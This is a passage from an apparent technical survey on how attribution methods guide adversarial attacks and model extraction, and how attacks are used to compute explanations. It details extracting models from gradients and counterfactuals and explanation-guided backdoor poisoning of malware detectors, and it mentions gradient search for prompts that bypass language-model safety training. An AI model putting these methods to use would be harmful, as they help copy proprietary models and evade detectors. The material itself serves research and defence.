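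These attacks had the same size limit and number of rounds, but integrated gradients took about 30 gradient computations per round, while the plain gradient took one. Huang and Kong also compared attacks at an equal 3,000 computations and a limit of 16/255. The scale-invariance attack, which also averages gradients over dimmed copies of the image but did not come from research on explanations, succeeded 56.0% of the time, against 63.8% for integrated gradients on the straight path. A method that skips some of the network's nonlinear steps on the backward pass reached 85.1%, and integrated gradients on the random path reached 88.2%. Most of the benefit came from the random path's noise, which nobody would add to make an explanation clearer.

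Ma and colleagues later combined integrated gradients with momentum. According to *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), that attack relies on the observation that integrated gradients are more similar across models than raw gradients are. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) compares attacks by computing changes on ResNet-34 and testing them on seven other networks. The plain momentum attack succeeded 36.8% of the time on Inception-v3, an older convolutional network, and 25.9% on Swin-T, a vision transformer. Adding integrated gradients raised these rates to 52.2% and 32.1%, and raised the average over all seven networks from 29.2% to 36.9%. But an attack that smooths the gradient by sampling points near the picture averaged 39.1% and did better than integrated gradients on six of the seven.

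### Refining the path

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, asked whether a better choice of path would make a better attack. They first tried averaging over several arbitrary baselines, as people do to make explanations less dependent on any one baseline. This attack had an average success rate of 13.6% against other networks and defences, compared with 50.8% for the earlier momentum attack. Even on the network used to produce the changes, it succeeded only 18.6% of the time, compared with 100% for the momentum attack.

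The running example shows why. The input (1, 1, 1) has a score of 1, and the baseline (2, 0, 0) has a score of 8. The integrated gradients are (−4, −3, 0), which sum to the change of −7 from baseline to input. The first feature gets −4 because its value is lower in the input than in the baseline, which lowers the score. An attacker who steps against these signs raises both x1 and x2. Raising x2 lowers the score by 3 per unit, but raising x1 increases it by 4, so the attack makes the "yes" stronger. The attribution accounts for the change from baseline to input, while the attacker needs the effect of changing the input further. A feature's attribution has the same sign as the effect of raising it only when the feature is higher in the input than in the baseline.

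Ren and colleagues therefore required baselines in which no pixel is brighter than in the picture. To make them, they sorted the brightness values in each colour channel, split the sorted list at random places, and lowered every value in a segment to that segment's minimum. Using six such baselines raised average success to 56.4%. The gradients along each path were still nearly parallel, so they also resized, padded or distorted the picture at random, and discarded any path from an original baseline that was no longer monotonic. This raised the average to 73.9%.

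Their ablations show that little of this gain comes from integration. They started with one point per path, one baseline and one random transformation, which gave a success rate of 59.2%, and increased one number at a time to 50. Fifty points along the path gave 67.9%, fifty baselines gave 75.0%, and fifty transformations gave 82.8%. When they allowed only six extra gradients in each round, the best setting was six transformations with one baseline each and a single point on each path, which is what their final attack uses. An integral approximated at one point is a gradient multiplied by a distance, so although the attack is still named after integrated gradients, it no longer does the averaging along a path that defined them.

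An attack that transforms blocks of the image and uses no attribution reached 67.2% with the same six extra gradients, 6.7 percentage points below the refined method. The refined method's advantage also depended on the network used to compute the changes. With Swin-T, another attack without integrated gradients did slightly better, at 74.5% against 73.0%. Ren and colleagues conclude that explanations and attacks need different things from an attribution, because a reader mostly looks at how large the numbers are, while a sign attack uses only their signs. They expect several newer versions of integrated gradients, which give cleaner pictures, to have the same problem with reversed signs.

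Other transfer attacks apply attribution inside the network, because two networks that have learned the same task may respond to similar shapes and textures even where their pixel gradients differ. Zhu and colleagues describe three such methods. The feature importance-aware attack averages the gradient at an intermediate layer over randomly altered copies of the picture to find the internal features that matter consistently. The neuron attribution-based attack divides the output among the neurons of that layer, much as integrated gradients divides it among pixels. Both attacks then weight the internal features by importance and change the picture to disrupt those that support the correct class. The double adversarial neuron attribution attack replaces the straight path used in integrated gradients with a curved one.

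Attacks that use attribution to internal units have not clearly outperformed those that use attribution to pixels. Ren and colleagues computed changes on ResNet-18 and tested them against four vision transformers. The average success rate was 39.5% for the neuron attribution-based attack, 37.5% for momentum integrated gradients, and 62.3% for the refined attack. Using internal units also requires the attacker to choose a layer, and a good choice for one architecture may have no counterpart in another.

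### Ranking words before replacing them

In text, the smallest change an attacker can make is to replace a whole character or word, so choosing where to make the replacement matters more than it does in an image.

HotFlip, an attack by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues from 2017, uses the gradient for this choice. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single one marking which letter it is. Replacing letter A with letter B turns one entry from one to zero and another from zero to one, so by the first-order formula the loss changes by roughly

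∂loss/∂x_B − ∂loss/∂x_A.

If the derivative of the loss is 0.9 for the new character and 0.2 for the current one, the estimated gain in loss is 0.7. One backward pass gives this estimate for every character at every position. A text of 100 characters in an alphabet of 70 has 6,900 possible replacements, and the attacker can rank them all without running the classifier on any of them. The estimate can be poor, because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes and replacing a character is a large one. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising sequences of edits and extends each of them. The same method works for words. Researchers have also used gradients to search for prompts that bypass language models' safety training.

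TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the classifier's probabilities. It deletes each word in turn and scores the word by how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the deletion changes the decision, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the new class. These scores form a saliency map made without gradients. Starting with the most important word, the attack tries synonyms that have the same part of speech and keep the meaning of the sentence close to the original. If one of them changes the decision, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers the probability of the original class and moves on to the next word.

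The effect of deleting a word does not reliably predict the effect of replacing it. In "the film was not good", deleting "not" reverses the meaning, but "not" has no synonym that would help the attacker. A less important word with an ambiguous synonym may be a better target.

The ranking still contributes a great deal. Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words, keeping the share of replaced words and the rest of the attack the same. On all three datasets they tried, classifiers built on the language model BERT kept most of their accuracy under the random version but lost most of it under the ranked version. Unlike the white-box attacks that used integrated gradients, this attack had no access to gradients, so it needed one query to the classifier per word to produce the ranking.

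## What a published explanation gives an attacker

A bank that refuses a loan may send the applicant an explanation with the decision. Because the bank runs the model on its own servers, outsiders can't compute its gradients. An explanation gives them information they could otherwise get only by sending many inputs, if at all. An attacker can use it to build a copy of the model. Researchers call this model extraction and usually measure its success by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original make the same decision. The attacker can then use the copy for a transfer attack on the bank's model.

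### Rebuilding a model from its gradients

Suppose a service returns the score and the input gradient for any input. In the running example, f(x) = 4·x1 − 3·x2 + 0·x3, a single request returns the gradient (4, −3, 0), which contains all the weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that one request reveals the weights of any linear model, however many features it has. An attacker who gets only scores needs one request per feature and one more for the constant term, which makes four here. The input (0, 0, 0) has the score 0, so the constant is zero, and the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the scores 4, −3 and 0.

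Presenting the gradient in another form hides little. If the service returns the gradient of the probability p of "yes", the attacker can recover the weights by dividing it by p(1 − p). At (1, 1, 1), p is 0.731, so the attacker divides the gradient, (0.786, −0.590, 0), by 0.197. Integrated gradients from a known baseline also reveal the weights, once the attacker divides each attribution by the feature's change from its baseline value. A map of absolute values, (4, 3, 0), hides the signs, but an attacker who knows that there is no constant term can work them out from the score of 1 at (1, 1, 1), because 4 − 3 is the only combination that gives 1.

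A neural network takes more work because its gradient varies. Milli and colleagues proved a bound for two-layer networks, which have a single hidden layer, here with h units:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0).

Each hidden unit switches on at a plane in input space. Between these planes the gradient is constant, and crossing the plane of unit i changes it by exactly wᵢAᵢ, up to sign. The attacker therefore picks a random line, searches along it for the points where the gradient jumps, and gets one unit's weights from each jump. A few more queries determine the signs. With high probability, the attacker needs on the order of h·log h queries for h hidden units, and the copy computes the same function as the original everywhere. With outputs alone, the attacker would need on the order of d·h queries, where d is the number of features. The proof requires the vectors Aᵢ to be linearly independent,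 so the network can't have more hidden units than features.

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients. With a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when it used outputs alone. The same architecture on small colour photos took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the attacker used ResNet-18 to copy VGG11.

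Counting queries overstates the power of gradients, because a single gradient for a digit contains 784 numbers. In the simplest test, on a one-layer network, one gradient query replaced 784 output queries and gave the attacker about the same amount of information. Needing fewer queries still helps an attacker who pays per query or wants to avoid notice.

### How counterfactuals disclose the boundary

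An ordinary query shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on. A counterfactual explanation also gives a point at or just beyond the boundary. If it is the closest such point by Euclidean distance, it also gives the boundary's direction there. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. This is because a ball growing around the input first touches the boundary at that point, so the ball and the boundary have the same tangent plane there.

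In the running example, the closest counterfactual to (1, 1, 1) is (0.84, 1.12, 1). The edit is (−0.16, 0.12, 0), which is proportional to (−4, 3, 0). The boundary must be the plane through (0.84, 1.12, 1) perpendicular to the edit, so its equation is 4·x1 = 3·x2. The attacker can predict all of the model's decisions, though not the scale of its scores.

How much a counterfactual reveals depends on the distance the service minimises. If the service minimises the sum of changes instead, it returns (0.75, 1, 1). The attacker learns that no feature has a larger weight than x1, but not the ratio between the weights. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one exact counterfactual is enough to recover a linear classifier under a smooth distance such as Euclidean length. Under the sum of changes or the largest change, the attacker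 needs at most one more counterfactual than there are features. For a bank that uses 20 features, that is at most 21 counterfactuals, which is still a small number to collect.

When the boundary is curved, each closest counterfactual gives one tangent plane, and the attacker has to combine many of them to approximate the boundary. If the "yes" region is convex and smooth, Dissanayake and Dutta show that the expected share of wrong decisions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/(d−1)), for n counterfactuals and d features. At that rate, halving the error could take twice as many counterfactuals with 3 features and about 1,000 times as many with 21.

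Attackers do much better than this in experiments. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied small neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit-card default. They queried each network with records like those in its training data, then trained the copy on the records and the counterfactuals it returned. After 1,000 queries, fidelity was about 94%, 93% and 98% on the three datasets. When the attacker knew nothing about the data and sent random inputs, fidelity on the income data was about 85%. Returning several different counterfactuals per query made the copies better.

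For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy of the income model on 8,059 labels without counterfactuals, and it reached a fidelity of only 81%. This baseline is weak because the copy's accuracy was 76%, about the same as always predicting the lower income on that dataset.

Their method also wastes information, because a copy trained on a query and its counterfactual as ordinary examples tends to put its boundary midway between them, although the real boundary is next to the counterfactual. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects this by also requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which gives two points close to the boundary on opposite sides. A bank that explains only refusals would not answer the second request, so Dissanayake and Dutta train the copy to place counterfactuals on or beyond its boundary. With 400 queries, this raised fidelity from 89% to 99% on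 credit-card default and from 91% to 94% on income.

Decision trees split the input space into boxes, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere, but counterfactuals still expose them. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, describe an attack that requests the closest counterfactual to the centre of a box. The feature that changed, and its new value, show where the tree splits. The attacker cuts the box there and repeats the procedure on both parts, until no box contains a counterfactual. The copy agrees with the original on every input. However, the attack requires a service that will search for counterfactuals inside any box the attacker names, and Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, object that real services rarely offer this.

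### Separating the explanation from the rest of the attack

An attack that uses explanations may succeed for reasons other than the explanations, such as a better way of choosing queries. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of such attacks and found that many of the studies changed several things at once. They recommend comparing the same attacker's results with and without the explanation.

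Magara and colleagues compared ranked and random feature selection in Autolycus, an attack that uses LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods that need only a model's outputs. Autolycus creates new queries by changing the highest-ranked features of earlier ones. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, choosing features by their SHAP ranking gave an average fidelity 0.16 percentage points lower than choosing them at random. The ranking raised fidelity for some models and lowered it for others, by up to around 10 points.

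LIME also divides each numerical feature into ranges and returns the edges of the range that contains the input. Starting from these edges when changing a feature raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 41. But by default the edges are quartiles of a reference dataset and don't depend on the model. Attackers who computed quartiles from their own data gained just as much, provided the data was representative. When they had records from only a few of the classes, the service's edges raised fidelity by 5.4 points more than their own. The finding does not extend to gradients and counterfactuals, which depend on the model.

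In computer security, attributions have guided attacks without any service publishing them. Companies that make malware detectors often train them on files submitted by outsiders. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who submits harmless files containing a chosen pattern, so that the detector learns to classify malware containing that pattern as harmless. They used SHAP to find features that strongly influence the detector's decisions. The attack had high success rates in several scenarios, on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps, and the defences they tried did not fully stop it. Because the attacker computes the attributions, a company could not prevent this attack by withholding its explanations.

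### The duty to explain and the wish to conceal

Milli and colleagues list three reasons for a company to keep a model secret: its commercial value, the risk that people will game it, and the risk that it will leak training data. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives an example of gaming. An applicant who was refused a loan could have got it with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer existing loan, but also by claiming to own two more pets, which the bank probably wouldn't check. An explanation that mentioned the pets would be faithful to the model but would invite false applications. In this case, the bank would do better to fix the model than to hide the flaw.

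The law pushes towards disclosure. Freiesleben cites Recital 71 of the EU's data protection regulation, which describes a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, though recitals guide interpretation and are not binding. Khouna and colleagues cite the transparency requirements in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. Otto and colleagues note that banking rules favour linear models because they are easy to explain. However, a single gradient or counterfactual can disclose a linear model completely.

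Security teams need explanations too. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) examined four systems that detect malware or software vulnerabilities and found that all four relied heavily on features unrelated to security. A company can act on such findings without showing the explanations to outsiders, whereas a bank has to give a loan applicant the explanation.

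A published explanation can expose the applicant's data as well as the model. In the running example with a baseline of zero, each attribution is a weight times a feature's value. Someone who knows the weights (4, −3, 0) and intercepts the attributions (8, −3, 0) can work out that x1 is 2 and x2 is 1, while x3 stays hidden because its weight is 0. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks of this kind on SHAP reports, which work even if the applicant's record was never in the training data.

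Copying a model is not always hostile. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could use a copy to estimate their chances before applying, because a formal application can lower their credit score.

### Coarser, noisier or fewer explanations

Smoothing the explanation is a weak defence. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and found practically no difference in how quickly an attacker could copy the model. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so averaging doesn't change it. A service could instead return only a ranking of features, which on average didn't help the Autolycus attack. But an applicant who learns from the ranking that income matters most still doesn't know how much more income would be enough.

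Adding noise can hurt honest users more than attackers. Suppose the service adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each entry of (4, −3, 0). An applicant who asks once has about a 36% chance of seeing x2 ranked above x1. An attacker who averages 100 replies reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.2. Giving the same noisy reply whenever an input is repeated doesn't prevent this, because a linear model has the same gradient at every input, so the attacker can average replies to different inputs.

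Differential privacy adds noise in a way that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, a 2025 paper on extraction from counterfactuals, applies it to the model, to the explanation generator, or to both. A private model can still be copied, as Oksuz and colleagues stress, because the guarantee covers the training records and not the model's behaviour. They also collected measurements of several defences:

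| Defence | Attacker's aim | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small adversarial changes to the explanation | Copy an image classifier | Attack accuracy changed by 0.49 to 0.65 points |
| Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy | Copy a classifier | Agreement with the original fell towards the level without counterfactuals; some usefulness to applicants remained |
| Clipping, masking and noise on attributions | Identify training records | Leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%; explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average |

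The third row has the best figures, but the study behind it did not test whether the same defence prevents copying.

Limiting the number of queries does little to stop attacks that need only a few hundred. Aïvodji and colleagues note that an attacker's queries would be hard to tell from ordinary customers' and could be spread over several accounts. Explaining only refusals does little to protect a linear model. Dissanayake and Dutta put the chance of recovering such a model from n random queries at 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the share of the input space that the model refuses. If v is one half, five queries are enough to recover it 97% of the time.

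Dissanayake and Dutta also compared ways of generating counterfactuals on a dataset of home-equity loans. After 200 queries, fidelity was 96% with the closest counterfactuals, 95% with counterfactuals designed to remain valid if the model changes slightly, and 82% with a method that uses a neural network to generate realistic applicants. This last method's counterfactuals often lie well inside the accepted region, so an applicant who followed one might change more than they needed to for approval.

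## Attributions computed along the path of an attack

Attackers use explanations to choose their edits, and since 2021 researchers have also used attacks to compute explanations. Their main reason is that the usual baseline for integrated gradients, a black image, is arbitrary. Black is meant to carry no signal, but Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) argue in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* that white noise carries no signal either, and nothing in the method favours one over the other.

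The choice of baseline matters because a pixel that matches the baseline gets no attribution. With a black baseline, Pan and colleagues' map of an elephant in shadow left out the elephant's body. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, found the same effect with dogs. More of the dog stood out when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, and the background stood out when the baseline was the same colour as the dog.

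An attack can supply a baseline that depends on the model and the input, namely the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Researchers then don't have to decide what an absence of signal looks like, but they still have to choose how to measure distance.

### From the edit to the baseline

The simplest way to explain a decision with an attack is to show the changes the attack makes. In *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, Rahnama and Tseng (2021) attack a picture under a Euclidean limit, keep the pixels that changed most, and highlight the segments of the picture where those pixels are densest. They then repeated the attack on only some of the pixels. An image network's accuracy fell to 7% when the attack could change only the 30% of pixels with the most extreme changes, but was 88% when it could change only the other 70%. The largest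 changes therefore account for most of the attack's effect, but this doesn't show that the network relied on those pixels in the original picture.

Displaying the edit also fails for some attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, so a map of the sizes of its changes is uniform. An explanation based on such an attack has to weight each change by its effect on the score.

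Wang and colleagues' method, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, computes ordinary integrated gradients along a straight line to the input, using the nearest adversarial example as the baseline. Finding the exact nearest one is NP-hard for the usual piecewise-linear networks, so in practice they run several attacks, including projected gradient descent and the Carlini and Wagner attack, and keep the closest adversarial example.

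They also tried using only the gradient at the boundary point. A deep network of this kind consists of many linear pieces, and the gradient at an input describes only the piece that contains it. If the nearest boundary lies in another piece, the gradient at the input may point towards a boundary that doesn't exist. The gradient at the boundary point avoids this problem but describes only one piece of the boundary. Integrating along the line covers all the pieces between the input and the boundary.

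### The shares in the running example

In the running example, f(x) = 4·x1 − 3·x2 + 0·x3, the input (1, 1, 1) has a score of 1 and the boundary has a score of 0. By completeness, the attributions from any boundary point add up to 1. The table shows how the score is divided among the features for each of the three minimal edits found earlier, alongside integrated gradients from zero.

| Baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
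|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | +4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest boundary point by Euclidean length | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest boundary point by largest change | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest boundary point by sum of changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the Euclidean measure, for example, the edit lowers x1 by 0.16, which takes 4 × 0.16 = 0.64 off the score, and raises x2 by 0.12, which takes off another 0.36. For any linear score, the Euclidean measure divides the credit in proportion to the squares of the gradient's entries, and the largest-change measure divides it in proportion to their absolute values. The sum-of-changes measure gives all the credit to the feature with the largest entry. Computing attributions this way therefore replaces the arbitrary choice of a baseline with a choice of how to measure the edit's size, which changes the attributions even for a linear model.

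The sign of x2's attribution also differs. Measured from zero, x2 gets −3, because raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the score. Measured from the boundary, it gets a positive share, because x2 would have to be higher for the decision to change. Suppose x1 is an applicant's income, x2 is their debt and "yes" means a loan. An applicant with an income of 1 and no debt has a score of 4. Integrated gradients from zero attributes all 4 to income. The Euclidean boundary method attributes 2.56 to income and 1.44 to debt. Debt gets a share even though the applicant has none, because the shortest path to losing the loan includes taking on debt. Because the model is linear, these shares are 64% and 36% for every applicant.

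The boundary attribution describes what an edit would have to change for the input to leave its class, whereas the attribution from zero describes what counted for and against that class. Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe the boundary because a classifier's task is to put an input on one side of it. This is reasonable if someone asks why a bank approved an application rather than rejecting it, but the boundary attribution is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know which parts of their record counted in their favor.

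Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's attributions matched boxes drawn around the objects in 1,500 ImageNet photographs. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of attribution inside the box was 0.54 for the boundary method, 0.50 for integrated gradients from a fixed baseline and 0.55 for SmoothGrad. The gradient at the boundary point scored 0.47, the same as the plain saliency map.

The boundary method had a much larger lead on the proportion of positive attributions inside the box, scoring 0.87 against 0.51 for integrated gradients. When a score is linear, each change in a minimal edit lowers the score, so every attribution from the edit is positive or zero regardless of what the picture shows. Part of the lead therefore probably comes from how the method is constructed, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of reference point may explain it. They also warn that the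 boxes sometimes leave out relevant objects or include too much background.

### Integrating along the attack itself

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients discards the route that the attack took and draws a straight line to its end point. Adversarial Gradient Integration, from Pan and colleagues, keeps the route:

1. Pick a wrong class at random and compute the input gradient of its output.
2. Move every feature by a fixed step in the direction that raises this output.
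3. Multiply each feature's step by the gradient of the original class's output. Add the resulting fall to the feature's attribution.
4. Repeat until the network returns the wrong class or the steps run out.

The method then repeats this for other wrong classes and adds up the results. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a random sample of 20 wrong classes is enough, because the explanations improve little beyond about ten.

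With the paper's step size of 0.05, three steps turn the running example's "yes" into a "no". The score falls from 1 to −0.05, with 0.6 of the fall (57%) attributed to x1 and 0.45 (43%) to x2. These shares follow the largest-change measure because the steps use signs. The total is 1.05 instead of 1 because the last step goes past the boundary.

Using several wrong classes lets the method explain separately why the model chose its answer over each one. In a photograph of a koala in a tree, Pan and colleagues' map for "koala, not toilet tissue" highlighted only the animal. Their map for "koala, not polecat" also highlighted part of the trunk, perhaps because polecats don't live in trees. A single map for "koala" couldn't show this difference, though this is only one picture.

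Their argument for the curved path is weaker. The last layer of a network is usually linear in the features φ computed by the layers before it, so the most direct route to another class is a straight line in the space of those features. Pan and colleagues argue that steepest ascent on the input follows this line. But if the wrong class's score is w·φ(x), and J is the table of rates at which the features change with the inputs, a small step along the input gradient moves the features in the direction JJᵀw, which generally differs from the straight line's direction, w. Using only the signs of the gradient moves the path further from the line. Better evidence for the curved path is that the heatmaps became more scattered when Pan and colleagues replaced it with a straight one.

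Wang and colleagues object that such a path may not end at a nearby adversarial example, and that a curved path can give different attributions to two interchangeable features.

### MFABA and the trapezoid rule

The attack already computes a gradient at every step. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, store these gradients and use them for the explanation, so that one short attack is enough. Write gⱼ for the gradient of the loss L at the attack's j-th point and dⱼ for the step from there to the next point. The attribution of feature i is

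Aᵢ = Σⱼ ½ (gⱼ + gⱼ₊₁)ᵢ · (dⱼ)ᵢ.

Zhu and colleagues derive this from a second-order approximation of the loss,

L(xⱼ₊₁) ≈ L(xⱼ) + gⱼ·dⱼ + ½ dⱼ·H dⱼ,

where H is the table of second derivatives. Computing H for an image would be far too expensive. But H dⱼ is approximately the change in the gradient over the step, gⱼ₊₁ − gⱼ, and the attack has computed both gradients already. Substituting gives

gⱼ·dⱼ + ½ (gⱼ₊₁ − gⱼ)·dⱼ = ½ (gⱼ + gⱼ₊₁)·dⱼ,

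and separating this by feature and adding up the steps gives the formula.

This is the trapezoid rule, the standard way to approximate an integral by averaging a function's values at the two ends of each interval. MFABA therefore approximates the same path integral as a first-order method does, but with a better sum. The integrated gradients algorithm that Samek and colleagues give uses the gradient at the start of each interval instead.

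The score f(x) = x² − 1 from the discussion of DeepFool shows the difference. Going from x = 3 to the boundary at x = 1 lowers the score by 8, and the gradient falls from 6 to 2. With a single step of −2, the starting gradient gives a change of −12, while the average of the two gradients, 4, gives the correct −8. With four equal steps, using the gradient at the start of each step still gives −9. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of a step, known as the trapezoid rule, is exact for any quadratic function but not for more complicated ones.

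*MFABA* compares the sum of the attributions with the actual change in loss. Using the trapezoid rule reduced the error from 10.2% to 4.2% for a network trained on small colour photos with 100 classes, and from 2.1% to 1.2% for an ImageNet network. (The formula printed for this error would give 1 for a perfect method, so the figures make sense only as distances from 1.)

The attack usually takes 3 to 10 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, while integrated gradients takes 30 to 200, according to the paper. So few points are enough partly because the adversarial example is much closer to the input than a black image is. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, MFABA explained 51.6 images per second, compared with 6.8 for integrated gradients, 0.37 for Boundary-based Integrated Gradients and 0.28 for Adversarial Gradient Integration. MFABA never computes higher-order derivatives,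 although some later papers say they slow it down. The correction needs only one extra gradient, at the end of the path.

*MFABA* also uses a class's softmax probability instead of its score, because the score can rise even when an attack moves the decision away from that class. In the paper's example, an attack changes the scores of three classes from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6), which moves the decision from the third class to the second. The third class's score still rises, so an attribution of that score would have the wrong overall sign. Its softmax probability falls from 0.356 to 0.338.

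### Averaging over altered copies

AttEXplore, published in 2024, borrows more from transfer attacks. At each step it makes 20 copies of the current picture, adds noise to each, and randomly strengthens or weakens its spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that make up an image. It averages the loss gradient over the copies, takes a sign step, and credits each feature with its average gradient times the change in that feature. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) traces the frequency changes to an earlier attack designed to transfer between networks. Altering the picture substitutes for altering the network's parameters.

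In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried ten transfer attacks in this role and reported an average improvement of 7.57% over AttEXplore. One of the attacks was momentum integrated gradients, which is itself based on an explanation method, integrated gradients.

Transfer attacks average the gradient to remove the peculiarities of one network, but a faithful explanation of that network should include those peculiarities, especially if it is used to find the network's faults. Averaging over altered pictures may therefore give a clearer map of what many networks would use, but a less accurate account of the network being explained.

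Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer, or FAMPE, changes how AttEXplore alters the copies. It separates coarse patterns from fine detail at a cut-off computed for each picture, then weights the coarse part by α and the fine part by 1 − α. The best α depends on the network, and was 0.1 for one vision transformer, MaxViT-T, and 0.8 for another, ViT-B/16. At α = 0.1, however, the gradients come from pictures that differ greatly from the one being explained, because they keep on average a tenth of the coarse pattern's strength. Yavari and colleagues also acknowledge that FAMPE's attributions add up to the change in loss only approximately, because the average gradient over altered copies is not the gradient at the point itself.

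### Unrealistic points on the path

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, object to integrating over inputs the model was never meant to handle. The midpoint between a picture and a black image is a dimmed picture, and several steps of an attack produce a picture the network no longer recognises. Nothing in training ensures that the gradients at such points are meaningful. They also argue that once an attack has destroyed the important features, one can no longer measure the importance of the rest.

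Local Attribution stays inside a small box around the input, where each feature can move by up to a twentieth of its value. It samples points in the inner half of the box, takes one attack step from each, and averages the gradient times the step. The attack step is necessary because random changes are as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, so their average effect is zero to first order.

The objection is sound, but the remedy only partly addresses it. Zhu and colleagues count a point as unrealistic if the model's decision differs from the original one. By this definition, a clear photograph of another animal is unrealistic, and a meaningless pattern is realistic if it keeps the original label. The box also doesn't guarantee that the decision stays the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, it lets a pixel of brightness 0.5 change by 0.025, over three times the change that made a model label the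 panda a gibbon.

Scaling the box by each feature's value also has the same defect as the black baseline, because a feature whose value is zero can't change and gets no attribution. In the running example at (2, 1, 1), a step that raises the loss gives attributions in the ratio 8 : 3 : 0. Integrated gradients from zero gives (8, −3, 0), so for this linear model the local method gives the same proportions without the minus sign. Zhu and colleagues tried a box of constant size, which would avoid the problem, but it scored worse in their tests.

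A defender of the longer paths can reply that the model is a function on all inputs, and that completeness holds whether or not the points on the path look natural. *ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this result: for any sequence of small steps, if each step is multiplied by the gradient at its starting point, the sum of the products approximates the change in the output between the two ends. This works because each product approximates the change in the output over its step, and the intermediate outputs cancel when these changes are added. *ABE* builds on this result to provide a software framework that lets users plug in any attack. But because completeness holds for every path, it gives no reason to prefer an attack's path to a straight line from a black image.

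*ABE* offers another reason, based on a theorem about attribution methods that are both complete and "linear". A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem shows that methods with both properties can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. Attack-based methods are not linear. In the running example, x1's share of 64% would change if the weight of x2 changed. *ABE* concludes that attack-based methods must do better than random selection, but this doesn't follow, because a method to which the theorem doesn't apply may still be no better than guessing.

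### Insertion and deletion tests

Theory offers little support for these methods, so the case for them rests mostly on two tests. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the original pixels in order of attribution, highest first. After each step the tester records the probability of the original class, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A high score means that restoring the top-ranked pixels was enough to raise this probability quickly. The deletion test starts from the full image and blanks out pixels in the same order, so a low score is better.

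Both tests use only the ranking of the features. They can't distinguish a 64/36 split from a 57/43 split in the running example, because x1 ranks first in both splits. This may be why MFABA scored almost the same on Inception-v3 with sign steps (0.537) as with steps along the gradient (0.541).

In the running example, the insertion test favours integrated gradients from zero. Restoring features in its order, x1, x3, x2, gives scores of 4, 4 and 1, while the Euclidean boundary ranking, x1, x2, x3, gives 4, 1 and 1. Integrated gradients also does better on the deletion test, with scores of −3, −3 and 0, compared with −3, 0 and 0 for the boundary ranking. Both tests blank out features by setting them to zero, so they measure the same kind of contribution as an attribution from zero.

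On deep networks, the attack-based methods usually get the best scores on the insertion test. The table shows insertion scores from five papers, all for Inception-v3 on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Pan and colleagues | *MFABA* | Local Attribution paper | *ABE* | Yavari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency map | 0.537 | 0.279 | 0.312 | 0.533 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.294 | 0.322 | 0.109 | 0.321 | 0.199 |
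| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | – | 0.484 | 0.205 | 0.484 | – |
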